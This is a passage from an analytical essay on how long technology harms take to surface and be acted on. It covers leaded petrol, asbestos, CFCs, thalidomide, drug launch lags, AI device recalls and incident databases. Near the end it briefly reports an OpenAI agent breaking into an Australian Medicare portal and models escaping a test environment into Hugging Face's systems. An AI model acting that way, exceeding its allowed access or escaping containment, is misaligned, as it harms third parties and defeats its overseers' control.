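Wide use can also hide a harm by leaving no unexposed people to compare users with. Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's chief scientific authority, found lead in factory workers who did not handle the additive, and later in farmers in a remote Mexican village. He concluded that such levels were natural and harmless, but these comparison groups were also contaminated. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson challenged Kehoe's conclusion. Patterson and his colleagues had measured lead in Greenland ice, ancient mummies and fish from the deep Pacific, and they estimated that modern people carried about 600 times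 as much lead in their bodies as their pre-industrial ancestors.

Gradual adoption helps because it leaves non-users whom researchers can compare with early adopters, but they have to make the comparison before everyone is exposed. After that, they can only compare people with more and less exposure. The paediatrician Herbert Needleman did this in 1979 by measuring lead in the milk teeth of more than 2,000 children. Higher levels were associated with lower IQ.

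CFCs differed from lead and asbestos because no study of their users would have revealed the main harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them down and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Scientists were already studying other threats to ozone. Paul Crutzen and others had warned in the early 1970s that nitrogen from human activities could do similar damage, according to IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021).

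This was learning over time, and faster adoption would only have added more gas. One refrigerator did negligible damage, while hundreds of millions of appliances and spray cans could damage the whole ozone layer. (German solar inverters, which endangered the power grid only once there were many of them, are a later example of a harm that depends on scale.)

International rules came only in the mid-1980s (Mégie, 2006). Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and in March 1989 ministers in Brussels accepted the need to end all production of the listed CFCs. The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that action since 1987 prevents 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts.

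Joe Farman, whose team reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, attributed the likely escape from worse damage to "good fortune rather than good judgement" in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*. Nobody had used the decades before 1974 to look for harm to the ozone layer. The damage happened to build up slowly enough for atmospheric chemists to understand it in time.

### Why some warnings led to action

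It is more useful to sort failures than technologies, because asbestos and lead each caused several kinds of harm.

| Failure | When found | Who held the main evidence | Who bore the cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical fires | Early | Fire insurers | Insurers and owners | Corrected in time |
| Asbestosis | Early | Inspectors, doctors and employers | Workers | Largely ignored |
| Low-level lead poisoning | Predicted early, demonstrated after wide use | Lead industry until the 1960s | The public, especially children | Corrected decades late |
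| Asbestos cancers | After wide use | Doctors and employers | Workers and neighbours | Corrected decades late |
| Ozone depletion | After wide use | Independent scientists | Everyone | Corrected before the worst damage |

Slow adoption clearly helped with only one of these failures, electrical fires, where the discovery lag was already short. It did not save asbestos workers, because officials made so little use of the time. Leaded petrol is a weak test of the idea because it went from first sale to most of the US market in about 12 years.

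People discover failures sooner when the harm is visible and its cause can be traced. A burnt mill can be inspected the next morning, whereas a mesothelioma patient may have forgotten a summer job with asbestos 40 years earlier. But visibility alone did not protect the lead workers of 1924 or steamboat passengers, whose boilers went on exploding for decades. Fire insurers had evidence from owners' claims, a financial reason to act because they paid for the damage, and the power to require safer wiring from anyone who wanted cover.

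Insurers also reacted early to asbestos, but their response limited only their own losses. By 1918, companies in the United States and Canada knew enough to refuse cover to asbestos workers, who went on breathing the same dust. Insurers later forgot this precaution, and asbestos claims cost US insurers enormous sums in the 1990s.

Companies often controlled the evidence that could hurt them. In the 1950s the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-term workers at Turner Brothers, a British asbestos manufacturer, had ten times the expected rate of lung cancer. The company's directors tried to suppress his research. When another manufacturer denied the American doctor Irving Selikoff access to its records, he used trade union records instead. He found asbestosis in 339 of 392 insulation workers with at least 20 years' exposure. Earlier research had concentrated on factories and largely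 missed these workers, who installed asbestos and often breathed more dust than factory workers did.

The lead industry had a near-monopoly on research until public money became available around 1970. Historians could find almost no original documents on GM's decision in public archives until 1991, according to *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*.

Substitutes mattered too, but their existence alone was not enough. By 1925, about two dozen other industrial countries were using alternative anti-knock additives, mostly alcohol. US government tests in 1933 found that petrol blended with 20% alcohol performed almost exactly as well as leaded fuel, but nobody published the results. Alcohol blends also cost more to make or handle, and Ethyl refused to supply its additive to dealers who sold them. Manufacturers had substitutes for most uses of asbestos by the 1970s,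 but industry cartels hindered their spread, and asbestos stayed cheap because its price left out the cost of illness.

The decisive change for leaded petrol came from the car industry. GM sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and in 1970 it announced that it would fit new cars with catalytic converters to meet clean air rules. Lead ruins the platinum inside the converters, so GM now needed an end to the fuel it had once promoted. The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction in lead in 1973, and the courts upheld its rules after a long legal battle. Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in US petrol fell by 50%, and the average American's blood lead level fell by 37%.

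Dependence can therefore decline as well as grow. Leaded petrol was easy to give up in 1925 and much harder by the 1950s, when the cars on the road ran on it, but it became easier again once carmakers had their own reason to switch. This makes the timing condition less strict than it may look, but just as important, because a society may suffer decades of harm before it escapes dependence.

The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, soon after experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims and saved 41 billion of an expected 67 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. A ban also leaves installed asbestos in place. In 2000 a court awarded damages to the family of a London surgeon who had died of mesothelioma at 47. He had breathed asbestos from damaged pipe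 insulation in the tunnels under his teaching hospital.

The 2001 volume concluded that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more in these histories than a lack of trusted information, and the European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* repeats that judgement. The volume observed that prevention has immediate costs for identifiable people, while the costs of doing nothing are usually later, vaguer and more widely spread. The four cases here fit that view reasonably well, and they suggest that the response lag is often the larger obstacle. But the agency's choice of cases would favour that conclusion even if most warnings led to prompt action.

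### Forgotten successes and false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner say that in every case in the 2001 volume, early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. Such a sample can show how warnings fail, but not how often. Suppose regulators deal with 90 of 100 hazards within five years and neglect the other ten for decades. A book about those ten would give the impression that regulators always ignore warnings.

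Gee and Greenberg describe a similar error in the opposite direction, which they call the "pensioners' party fallacy". Asbestos workers used to cite the healthy retired colleagues at the annual party as evidence that the factory was safe, overlooking those who had died. In histories of technology, the missing cases are the failures that somebody fixed early, which attract few historians because they produce few lawsuits or public inquiries. Many people have heard of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, but few could name a drug that its developer abandoned after a bad trial. Undiscovered failures are also missing, and including them would make the record look worse.

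Hindsight adds a further bias. A "first credible warning" is one that turned out to be right, but regulators at the time also had to deal with warnings that were wrong. Some of the authors had taken part in the disputes they describe. Gee had visited asbestos plants as a trade union safety adviser, and the lead industry had attacked Needleman's research on children's teeth. Their involvement gave them unusual knowledge of the cases and a reason to judge the companies harshly.

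The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) acknowledged the lack of false alarms in the first volume and set out to fill the gap. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that other writers had described as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk was not real. Their case list breaks down as follows:

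| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Acting on one risk would create or increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms concerned a maize disease, the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and swine flu. Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced goes further than their evidence. If half of the 32 unsettled cases proved harmless and met the other criterion, false alarms would rise from 4 to 20. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and most of their examples came from a small number of books and articles. The larger gap also remains, because the review does not count correct warnings that regulators heeded in time.

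In 1976, the US government's precaution against swine flu was itself a rapid rollout. Early that year, a new flu strain infected 12 soldiers at a US army base and killed one of them. The government decided to vaccinate the entire population of about 200 million. One adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but the advisory committee never properly discussed the idea. About 40 million people had been vaccinated by the time health officials noticed an excess of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. It affected roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others.

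By the 3/*p* rule, a trial would need 300,000 to 600,000 vaccinations to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such case, far more than an ordinary trial includes. Wide use revealed the problem within months, and officials suspended the programme in December. They could do so because doctors were reporting cases to a central agency and, with no pandemic in sight, stopping would do little harm. By then the agency had received reports of 107 cases of the syndrome, including six deaths.

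## Were medicines safer in countries that got them later?

Medicines offer better evidence than case histories selected for their bad outcomes. Companies have launched hundreds of drugs in one country months or years before another, which is the closest thing to a natural experiment on deployment lag. Researchers can check whether patients who got the same drug later came to less harm. A drug's launch lag in a country is the time between its first launch anywhere and its launch there.

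A late launch makes the timing condition easier to meet. Suppose a country gets a product *L* years after the first country, and its own window, from first local use to dependence, lasts *w* years. If news of failures crosses borders, the late country can still act in time as long as

discovery lag + response lag < *L* + *w*.

If the two lags add up to less than *L*, nobody in the late country need be harmed at all.

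Launch lags depend heavily on commercial and legal conditions, whereas an ideal experiment would assign them at random. Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman (2014), in *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs*, studied launches of 642 drugs in 76 countries and found that price regulation strongly delayed them. Such delays have little to do with how dangerous a drug is, which makes comparisons between early and late countries fairer. But companies also choose where to launch each drug first, and regulators hold up drugs that worry them, so drugs that launch late may differ from those that launch early in other ways.

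### Thalidomide and practolol

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide on 1 October 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. By 1960 West Germans were taking a million doses a day, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. The first known victim, a child with deformed ears, was born on Christmas Day 1956, before the drug went on sale. But a German paediatrician did not find until November 1961 that half of the mothers of deformed children had taken thalidomide in early pregnancy, according to Geraghty (2001), *Protecting the Public*. The discovery lag, counted from the start of sales, was just over four years. The drug was off the West German market before the end of 1961.

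| | West Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| On general sale | October 1957 to late 1961 | No |
| Known use | About 1 million doses a day in 1960 | 2.5 million tablets in company trials |
| Children harmed | About 5,000 | 17 |

The West German total comes from *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*, which also gives a worldwide figure of 10,000 or more affected births.

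The application to sell thalidomide in the United States reached Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in September 1960. A drug then won approval automatically if the agency did not object within 60 days. Without an objection, American sales could have begun a year before anyone linked the drug to birth defects. In an oral history for the FDA, Kelsey recalled that her supervisors had given her the application because it looked easy. The manufacturer, Richardson-Merrell, had submitted about 30 doctors' reports, but many were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. A chemist, a pharmacologist and Kelsey herself all found problems, and the agency kept asking for more evidence.

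Kelsey learned of the European experience late and by chance. In early 1961, while browsing the *British Medical Journal*, she saw a doctor's letter about painful nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time. This side effect was the main reason Germany had stopped over-the-counter sales, and Kelsey believed that European labels already warned of it, but the FDA had not heard about it. She asked Richardson-Merrell for more proof of safety. The FDA still had not approved the drug when news of the birth defects arrived, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962.

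Foreign sales had also encouraged complacency. Kelsey suspected that the application was so poor because thalidomide's success in Europe had made approval look like a formality. Few doctors had yet connected the drug with the birth defects it was causing, so more than three years of popularity looked like a good safety record.

The American trials could have revealed the harm if somebody had been looking for it, because thalidomide's worst effect was fairly common among the people at risk. Richardson-Merrell had supplied tablets to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave them to nearly 20,000 patients, including several hundred pregnant women. If there were 500 such women, the 17 affected children represent about 3% of their pregnancies. By the 3/*p* rule, following about 90 of these pregnancies to birth would have given a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

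The harm from practolol, a heart drug made by the British company ICI, was harder to detect in testing. ICI launched the drug in Britain in 1970. By the middle of the decade, doctors had linked it to a syndrome that damaged the eyes, skin and lining of the abdomen, and some patients lost their sight. ICI ended general sales in the mid-1970s. Researchers could not reproduce the syndrome in animals even when they knew what to look for, which makes practolol a clear case of learning by use. The United States had never approved the drug, so patients there avoided a hazard that more animal testing would probably have missed.

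### Launch lags and adverse reactions

Two famous escapes are weak evidence about ordinary drugs. *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag* (Olson, 2013) examined drugs that the FDA approved from 1990 to 2004, using the agency's database of suspected adverse reactions. Olson counted reports of serious reactions, hospitalisations and deaths in each drug's first two years after approval, so that older drugs would not look worse because they had been on sale for longer. The analysis adjusted for other differences between drugs, such as their novelty, the diseases they treated, and the age and sex of their users. Of the drugs studied, 228 had been launched abroad first, 149 of them in the European Union.

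Drugs with longer US launch lags had fewer reported risks after approval. Olson concluded that information from foreign experience had helped protect American patients.

In an earlier analysis, *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, Grabowski and Wang studied 293 drugs approved from 1992 to 2002. A 12-month lag between a drug's launch abroad and its launch in the United States was associated with 20 fewer reports of serious reactions a year (the average was 60) than a first launch in the United States. Being launched abroad first made no statistically significant difference by itself, so the length of the lag seemed to matter.

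The pattern also appears in Japan, where many drugs arrived late. *Drug safety and pharmaceutical regulation in the age of global development* (Ono, 2020) reports that drugs launched there more than six years late had about a quarter of the rate of safety-related regulatory actions.

These figures may exaggerate the benefit. If a drug's hazards are already known from patients abroad, its first local label can warn of them, so regulators have fewer warnings to add later even if just as many patients fall ill. American doctors may also be less likely to report a reaction that is already on the label, so reports could fall more than injuries do. Reporting is voluntary, and as Olson notes, the FDA especially encourages reports of risks that trials missed.

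There is also a bias in the other direction, because both American studies cover only drugs that the FDA approved. They leave out any drug that it rejected because of trouble abroad. A drug like thalidomide would not appear in the data, although keeping it off the American market was the greatest benefit of waiting.

Olson's second finding is harder to explain. Drugs launched first in the United States had fewer serious reactions than those launched first abroad, even though there was no foreign experience to learn from. The coefficient was −0.54 for less novel drugs and −0.53 for novel ones. If the model is exponential, as models of counts usually are, both coefficients correspond to roughly 40% fewer reports.

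The effect was almost the same for novel drugs, and novel drugs outnumbered less novel ones among those launched first in the United States. It is therefore unlikely that the effect arose because companies launched mainly imitative, low-risk drugs there first. Olson suggests that a first launch in the United States may be a sign of a strong application, since companies that expected trouble with the FDA could start elsewhere.

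Together, the two findings imply that, other things being equal, drugs that arrived after a short period abroad had the most reactions. A few months of foreign sales may reveal little, especially about hazards that take years to emerge. They can also make a drug harder to refuse because, as Olson points out, American patients and companies put more pressure on the FDA to approve a drug once another country has done so.

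### Foreign experience or stricter review?

Another way to compare countries is to count the drugs they withdrew for safety reasons. The consumer group Public Citizen looked at drugs first marketed in 1970 or later and withdrawn by the end of 1992 in at least one of four countries. Of the 56 it found, France had withdrawn 31, Germany 30, Britain 23 and the United States nine, BioWorld reported. A drug industry spokesman objected that these totals did not adjust for how many drugs each country had approved, since a country that approves more drugs can expect more withdrawals.

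He pointed to an older study with a different result. *Drug discontinuations in the United Kingdom and the United States* (Bakke, Wardell and Lasagna, 1984) found that, of the drugs introduced over the previous two decades, five had been discontinued in the United States and eight in Britain while their safety was in question. Among drugs introduced after 1974, there were four in the United States and three in Britain. Such cases made up about 2% of new drugs. A follow-up by Bakke and others in 1995 added Spain and again found similar rates.

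Similar withdrawal rates are only weak evidence that waiting didn't help. At a rate of 2%, a country that approves 250 drugs would withdraw about five. If foreign experience halved the risk, the country would withdraw two or three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Withdrawal rates also don't measure how many people a drug harmed before it was withdrawn. If two countries withdraw a drug on the same day, but one had sold it for six years and the other for one, each counts one withdrawal.

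Abraham and Davis (2005), in *A comparative analysis of drug safety withdrawals*, asked why Britain withdrew more than twice as many new prescription drugs as the United States between 1971 and 1992. They used interviews and previously closed regulatory records to test five explanations. Britain might have approved more drugs, companies might have brought less safe drugs there first, or British regulators might have been better at spotting problems after approval. Slow American reviews might also have let the FDA learn from European experience, or stricter American standards might have kept unsafe drugs off the market. Abraham and Davis concluded that stricter American review was the main reason.

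Abraham and Davis separately studied anti-inflammatory painkillers that the United States had refused on safety grounds. Britain approved them and later withdrew them on the same grounds. In these cases the American regulator did not need evidence from British patients to recognize the danger.

Sometimes a cautious country's demand for more evidence protected patients in countries that had already approved a drug. In 1991 most European countries authorised HA-1A, an antibody for sepsis from the biotechnology company Centocor, on the basis of a single large trial. The FDA thought the company's analysis might be biased and demanded another trial. Centocor stopped that American trial in early 1993 because too many patients in one group were dying, and withdrew the drug from Europe, where annual sales had reached $22 million. More than a year of use in Europe had not resolved the doubts about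 the drug.

If safety comes mostly from careful review, a country can be among the first to use a product and still be fairly safe, but if it comes mostly from foreign experience, some other country has to go first. Both played a part in the thalidomide case, since Kelsey's doubts about the evidence held the drug back long enough for the news from Germany to arrive.

Events after 1992 do not clearly favor one explanation over the other. That year, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews. Average review times fell from about 24 months in 1992 to 14 in 2002, and launch lags shrank too. *International and temporal comparative analysis of UK and US drug safety regulation* (2020) reports a dramatic rise in American safety withdrawals in 1993–2004 compared with 1971–1992, and attributes it to a more permissive culture at the FDA. But the loss of foreign experience could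 also have contributed.

Grabowski and Wang found no link between review time and serious reactions after accounting for launch lag and novelty. But Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found more adverse effects among drugs that regulators approved just before informal deadlines such as the end of December. Review time is a poor measure of care, since an application can sit unread for months and a well-staffed agency can work both quickly and carefully. Overall, the evidence supports some benefit from foreign experience, but careful review probably kept more drugs from reaching American patients than foreign experience did.

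### What patients lost by waiting

Delay also kept useful drugs from people who needed them. *PDUFA and Initial U.S. Drug Launches* (Olson, 2009) cites research from before the 1992 reform showing that Britain received new drugs an average of 27.7 months before the United States. The gap was 2.9 years for cancer drugs and 5.1 years for respiratory drugs. In the 1980s and early 1990s, AIDS activists campaigned for faster approval because many patients risked dying while they waited.

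The best-known attempt to measure such costs is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of a law that Congress passed in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. The law required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. Peltzman estimated that it had reduced the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) explains that he found little sign that the drugs lost were the ineffective ones. Ineffective drugs made up a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before it. Peltzman put the net cost to consumers at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

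Other causes may have contributed to the fall, but the number of new drugs also fell by 54% relative to Britain, so a worldwide slowdown in research cannot easily explain all of it. Peltzman considered the earlier losses from unsafe drugs trivial compared with the gains from innovation. But his American figures came from a country where an FDA reviewer had just kept out thalidomide, and a single disaster on the West German scale could have changed the calculation. His estimate also covers a rule that kept some drugs from ever being launched, which is different from receiving the same drugs later.

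Mulligan's reassessment used two newer cases, the easing of barriers to generic drugs and the rapid approval of COVID-19 vaccines. Generics are a useful test because patients have already used the same compounds for years, so delaying them provides little new information about safety. Mulligan found that the benefits of more competition outweighed the harm to innovation. For the vaccines, he calculated that faster approval had unprecedented net benefits for health and the economy. He also argued that people who cannot get a new treatment may turn to untested remedies outside the FDA's control, so a delay can add risks as well as reduce them.

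*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, a working paper by the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues, estimated that quicker access to drugs after the 1992 reform saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years, and that the loss from unsafe drugs was at most about 56,000. The lowest estimate of the gain is more than three times the highest estimate of the loss.

The comparison is indirect because Philipson and his colleagues estimated the economic gains from faster approvals and converted them into life-years, rather than counting patients whose lives were extended. Olson objects that a later version of the estimate overstates the benefit to consumers, because insured patients do not pay the full price of their drugs and so their demand is a poor guide to what a drug is worth to them. The estimate of the loss was deliberately pessimistic about drugs that were later withdrawn,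 but it left out any extra harm from drugs that stayed on the market. Even so, the estimated gains exceed the estimated losses by enough to suggest that faster review was worthwhile overall, at least for a regulator that still required clinical trials.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

An AI system offered online can reach most countries on the same day, so whole countries will less often get it late. Hospitals, banks and schools can still wait for others to try a tool first. Outside fields such as medicine, few AI products face an official like Kelsey who can refuse them, so the buyer usually decides whether to wait.

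Waiting helps a country only if another country uses the drug first, and which country goes first can change quickly. The number of new drugs launched first in the United States rose from 44 in 1982–1992 to 156 in 1993–2003, while the number launched first in the European Union fell from 260 to 151. Americans had often benefited from Europe's experience with new drugs, but they were now more often the first to take them. A lag reduces total harm if the first group of users is small or closely watched, but otherwise it mostly affects who is harmed.

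The late adopter also needs much the same product as earlier adopters. A drug's active ingredient stays the same, but foreign experience still does not transfer perfectly. Ono reports that drugs with a dose-finding study in Japan had about 60% fewer drug-related deaths there than those without one, other things being equal. AI products change more, since the supplier may replace the underlying model while a late adopter waits. Experience with the old version may still reveal problems with training staff or fitting the tool into their work, but it is weaker evidence about how often the new model makes mistakes.

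Finally, someone has to collect reports and pass them on. Researchers could study launch lags because the FDA kept a central database of adverse reactions and commercial records showed how much of each drug was sold. Even so, Public Citizen's Sidney Wolfe estimated that only one in ten reactions was reported. For AI, the developer often holds the usage figures. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether 50 reported failures come from a thousand uses or a billion.

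Good reports may still not change what users do. *The Unfinished Business of U.S. Drug Safety Regulation* (Evans and Flockhart, 2006) describes how manufacturers withdrew the stomach drug cisapride and two antihistamines because doctors kept prescribing them in dangerous combinations despite label warnings. The FDA could stop sales but could not make doctors follow the instructions. An AI supplier that runs its system on its own servers has more control, because it can block a dangerous use for every customer at once. It loses that control if it releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and keep.

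## How long do failures take to come to light?

Each failure has four dates: when it occurs, when somebody notices it, when they disclose it to the people affected or to the public, and when it enters a searchable public record. The discovery lag may end when somebody notices the failure, if that person can act on it, or only when they disclose it.

### A breach with exact dates

In June 2026 an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the agent internally and had asked it to research medical spending. The dates are unusually precise because an Australian minister later gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged these into a timeline.

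| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
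| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| By 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |
| 23 November | The minister releases the documents | 157 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*. It was still 18 June in California at the time. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Albanese criticised OpenAI's response.

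The breach involved two failures with different discovery lags. The first was the agent's behaviour, which OpenAI could act on as soon as its staff noticed it, at most 54 days after the breach. The second was the weakness in the portal, which only the Australian government could repair. Nobody there knew about the breach for 84 days, at least 29 of them after OpenAI had documented it. The email reporting the breach then sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for security tips from the public.

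### The benchmark from medicines

For medicines, researchers usually measure the time from a product's approval to the regulator's first public action on a new risk. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) covers all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. It counts withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on US drug labels) and public safety communications. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the products, or 32%, had at least one such event. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

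That median covers only the 71 products that had an event. About 16% of all 222 products had one within 4.2 years, and 31% had one within ten years. A product with no event in its first 4.2 years therefore still had roughly a one-in-six chance of having one by year ten.

Harms take this long to come to light mainly because drug trials are small and short. Most of the trials that support FDA approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge's report on the study. By the 3/*p* rule, a trial of 1,000 patients has a 95% chance of showing a harm only if the harm affects at least one patient in about 330. A harm that takes a year to develop will not appear in a six-month trial of any size.

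Events were about twice as frequent among products with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on earlier evidence of benefit, and among those approved close to a regulatory deadline. But products that the FDA reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest. Straightforward applications may take less time to review, which would fit the earlier evidence that review time is a poor measure of care.

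The figure of 4.2 years also depends on how long researchers follow the drugs and what they count. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for acute injuries, cites an older study that tracked drugs for up to 25 years. Half of all new boxed warnings came within seven years, and over the full period a drug had a 20% chance of receiving one or being taken off the market. Longer follow-up tends to raise the median because it includes failures that take longer to appear.

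Counting milder events shortens the measured delay. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a study of 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020, found that 69% had a safety action after approval, at a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions added ordinary warnings to the label, a type of event that Downing and colleagues did not count. Only six of the drugs received a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons.

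All three studies measure the time until the regulator acts. Doctors or the manufacturer may have suspected the problem long before then, so the 4.2 years include the discovery lag and part of the response lag. The measurement may also start late, since many drugs were already on sale abroad when the FDA approved them.

### Early recalls of AI medical devices

The FDA also keeps records on medical devices that use AI, such as software that reads scans. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 cleared devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%. A recall can be a correction, such as a software fix, or a removal.

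The 60 devices had 182 recalls between them, 109 of which were caused by errors in diagnosis or measurement. Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of the device's clearance, about double the rate earlier research reported for all devices cleared by the same route. When Lee and colleagues checked, 108 recalls (59.3%) were unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. Some manufacturers may have repaired their devices before the FDA formally closed the recall, so the share of faults that remained may have been lower.

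*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) covers 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, about 15 months, and the middle half of the recalls came between 263 and 1,092 days.

Fifteen months is much shorter than the 4.2 years for medicines, but part of the difference comes from the short history of AI devices. A device cleared in 2023 could appear in these studies only if its manufacturer recalled it early, because there had not been time for a later recall. Allowing for this, Lee and colleagues estimated that 3.4% of devices have a first recall within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. Recalls still cluster early, since the first year accounts for about 40% of the five-year risk,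 twice what a constant rate would give. Nobody yet knows much about what happens to these devices after ten years.

An early recall may mean that users and manufacturers are quick to spot faults, or that the device reached hospitals without proper testing. Almost all AI devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, which does not require a manufacturer to test a device on patients in a forward-looking trial. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, which points towards poor testing. If early recalls only reflected alert users, they should be about as common among well-tested devices as among the rest.

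The newer study gives weaker support. Ren and colleagues estimated that devices with missing information about clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies, but the plausible range ran from 0.84 to 3.52. That range includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the data don't firmly support the paper's conclusion that missing information was associated with more recalls.

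How widely a device is used probably also affects how soon its faults are found. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls and 99% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. Another possible explanation is that their devices are in more hospitals, where more people can run into a fault.

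The two explanations can both be true of the same recall. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a scanner program after eleven months because it measures tumours wrongly. The discovery lag was short, but a modest trial might have found the error before any patient was exposed to it. Quick recalls are also no evidence about faults that users cannot easily see. A program that is slightly less accurate for one group of patients may never prompt a complaint, and would then count among the 94% of devices with no recall.

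### How incident databases fill up

Chatbots and other general-purpose AI systems have no equivalent of the FDA's recall database. Some laws in the European Union and California require developers to report certain serious incidents to officials. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that these laws are narrow and do not require the reports to be made public.

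The public record of AI failures consists mostly of databases compiled from the news. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which anyone can add to. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents, based on 5,300 reports. It accepts alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD's monitor, which also draws on news coverage, reserves the word "incident" for actual harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that such differences in definition make the databases hard to compare. It also found no widely used system for collecting near misses with AI, although other high-risk industries routinely use near misses as warnings.

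On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The OECD monitor's entry on the incident, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), is dated ten days later and is an AI-generated summary of press coverage. A database built from such summaries cannot reveal a failure that no company, victim or journalist has made public.

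In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the AI Incident Database for late reports. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they count recent cases of a disease, because some patients are not yet in the statistics. The solution is to estimate how long reports usually take and scale up the latest counts accordingly.

For self-driving cars, the researchers modelled the delay between an incident and its report with a log-normal distribution. The logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve, with a mean of 2.84 and a standard deviation of 2.59. If the delay is in days, the median is e^2.84, or about 17 days, and about 59% of reports arrive within 30 days. If the database held six incidents that had happened 30 days earlier, the estimated true number would be about ten.

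The average delay in the data was 170 days, much longer than the median, because a few reports came very late. The fitted curve implies an average of about 490 days, so it is only a rough guide to those late reports. For deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, the median delay since 2021 was one day.

| What researchers measured | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
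| New medicines | FDA approval | First safety action by the FDA | Median 4.2 years |
| AI medical devices | FDA authorisation | Recall | Median 458 days |
| Self-driving car incidents | The incident | A report of it | Mean 170 days |
| Deepfake incidents since 2021 | The incident | A report of it | Median 1 day |

These figures don't show that AI failures come to light faster than those of drugs, because they measure delay from different starting points. The delay for medicines and devices is counted from the start of authorised use, while the delay for cars and deepfakes is counted from a particular incident, which may happen years after the product's launch. All four figures also leave out failures that nobody has found or reported. The researchers discarded reporting delays of more than five years, which removes some of the slowest cases.

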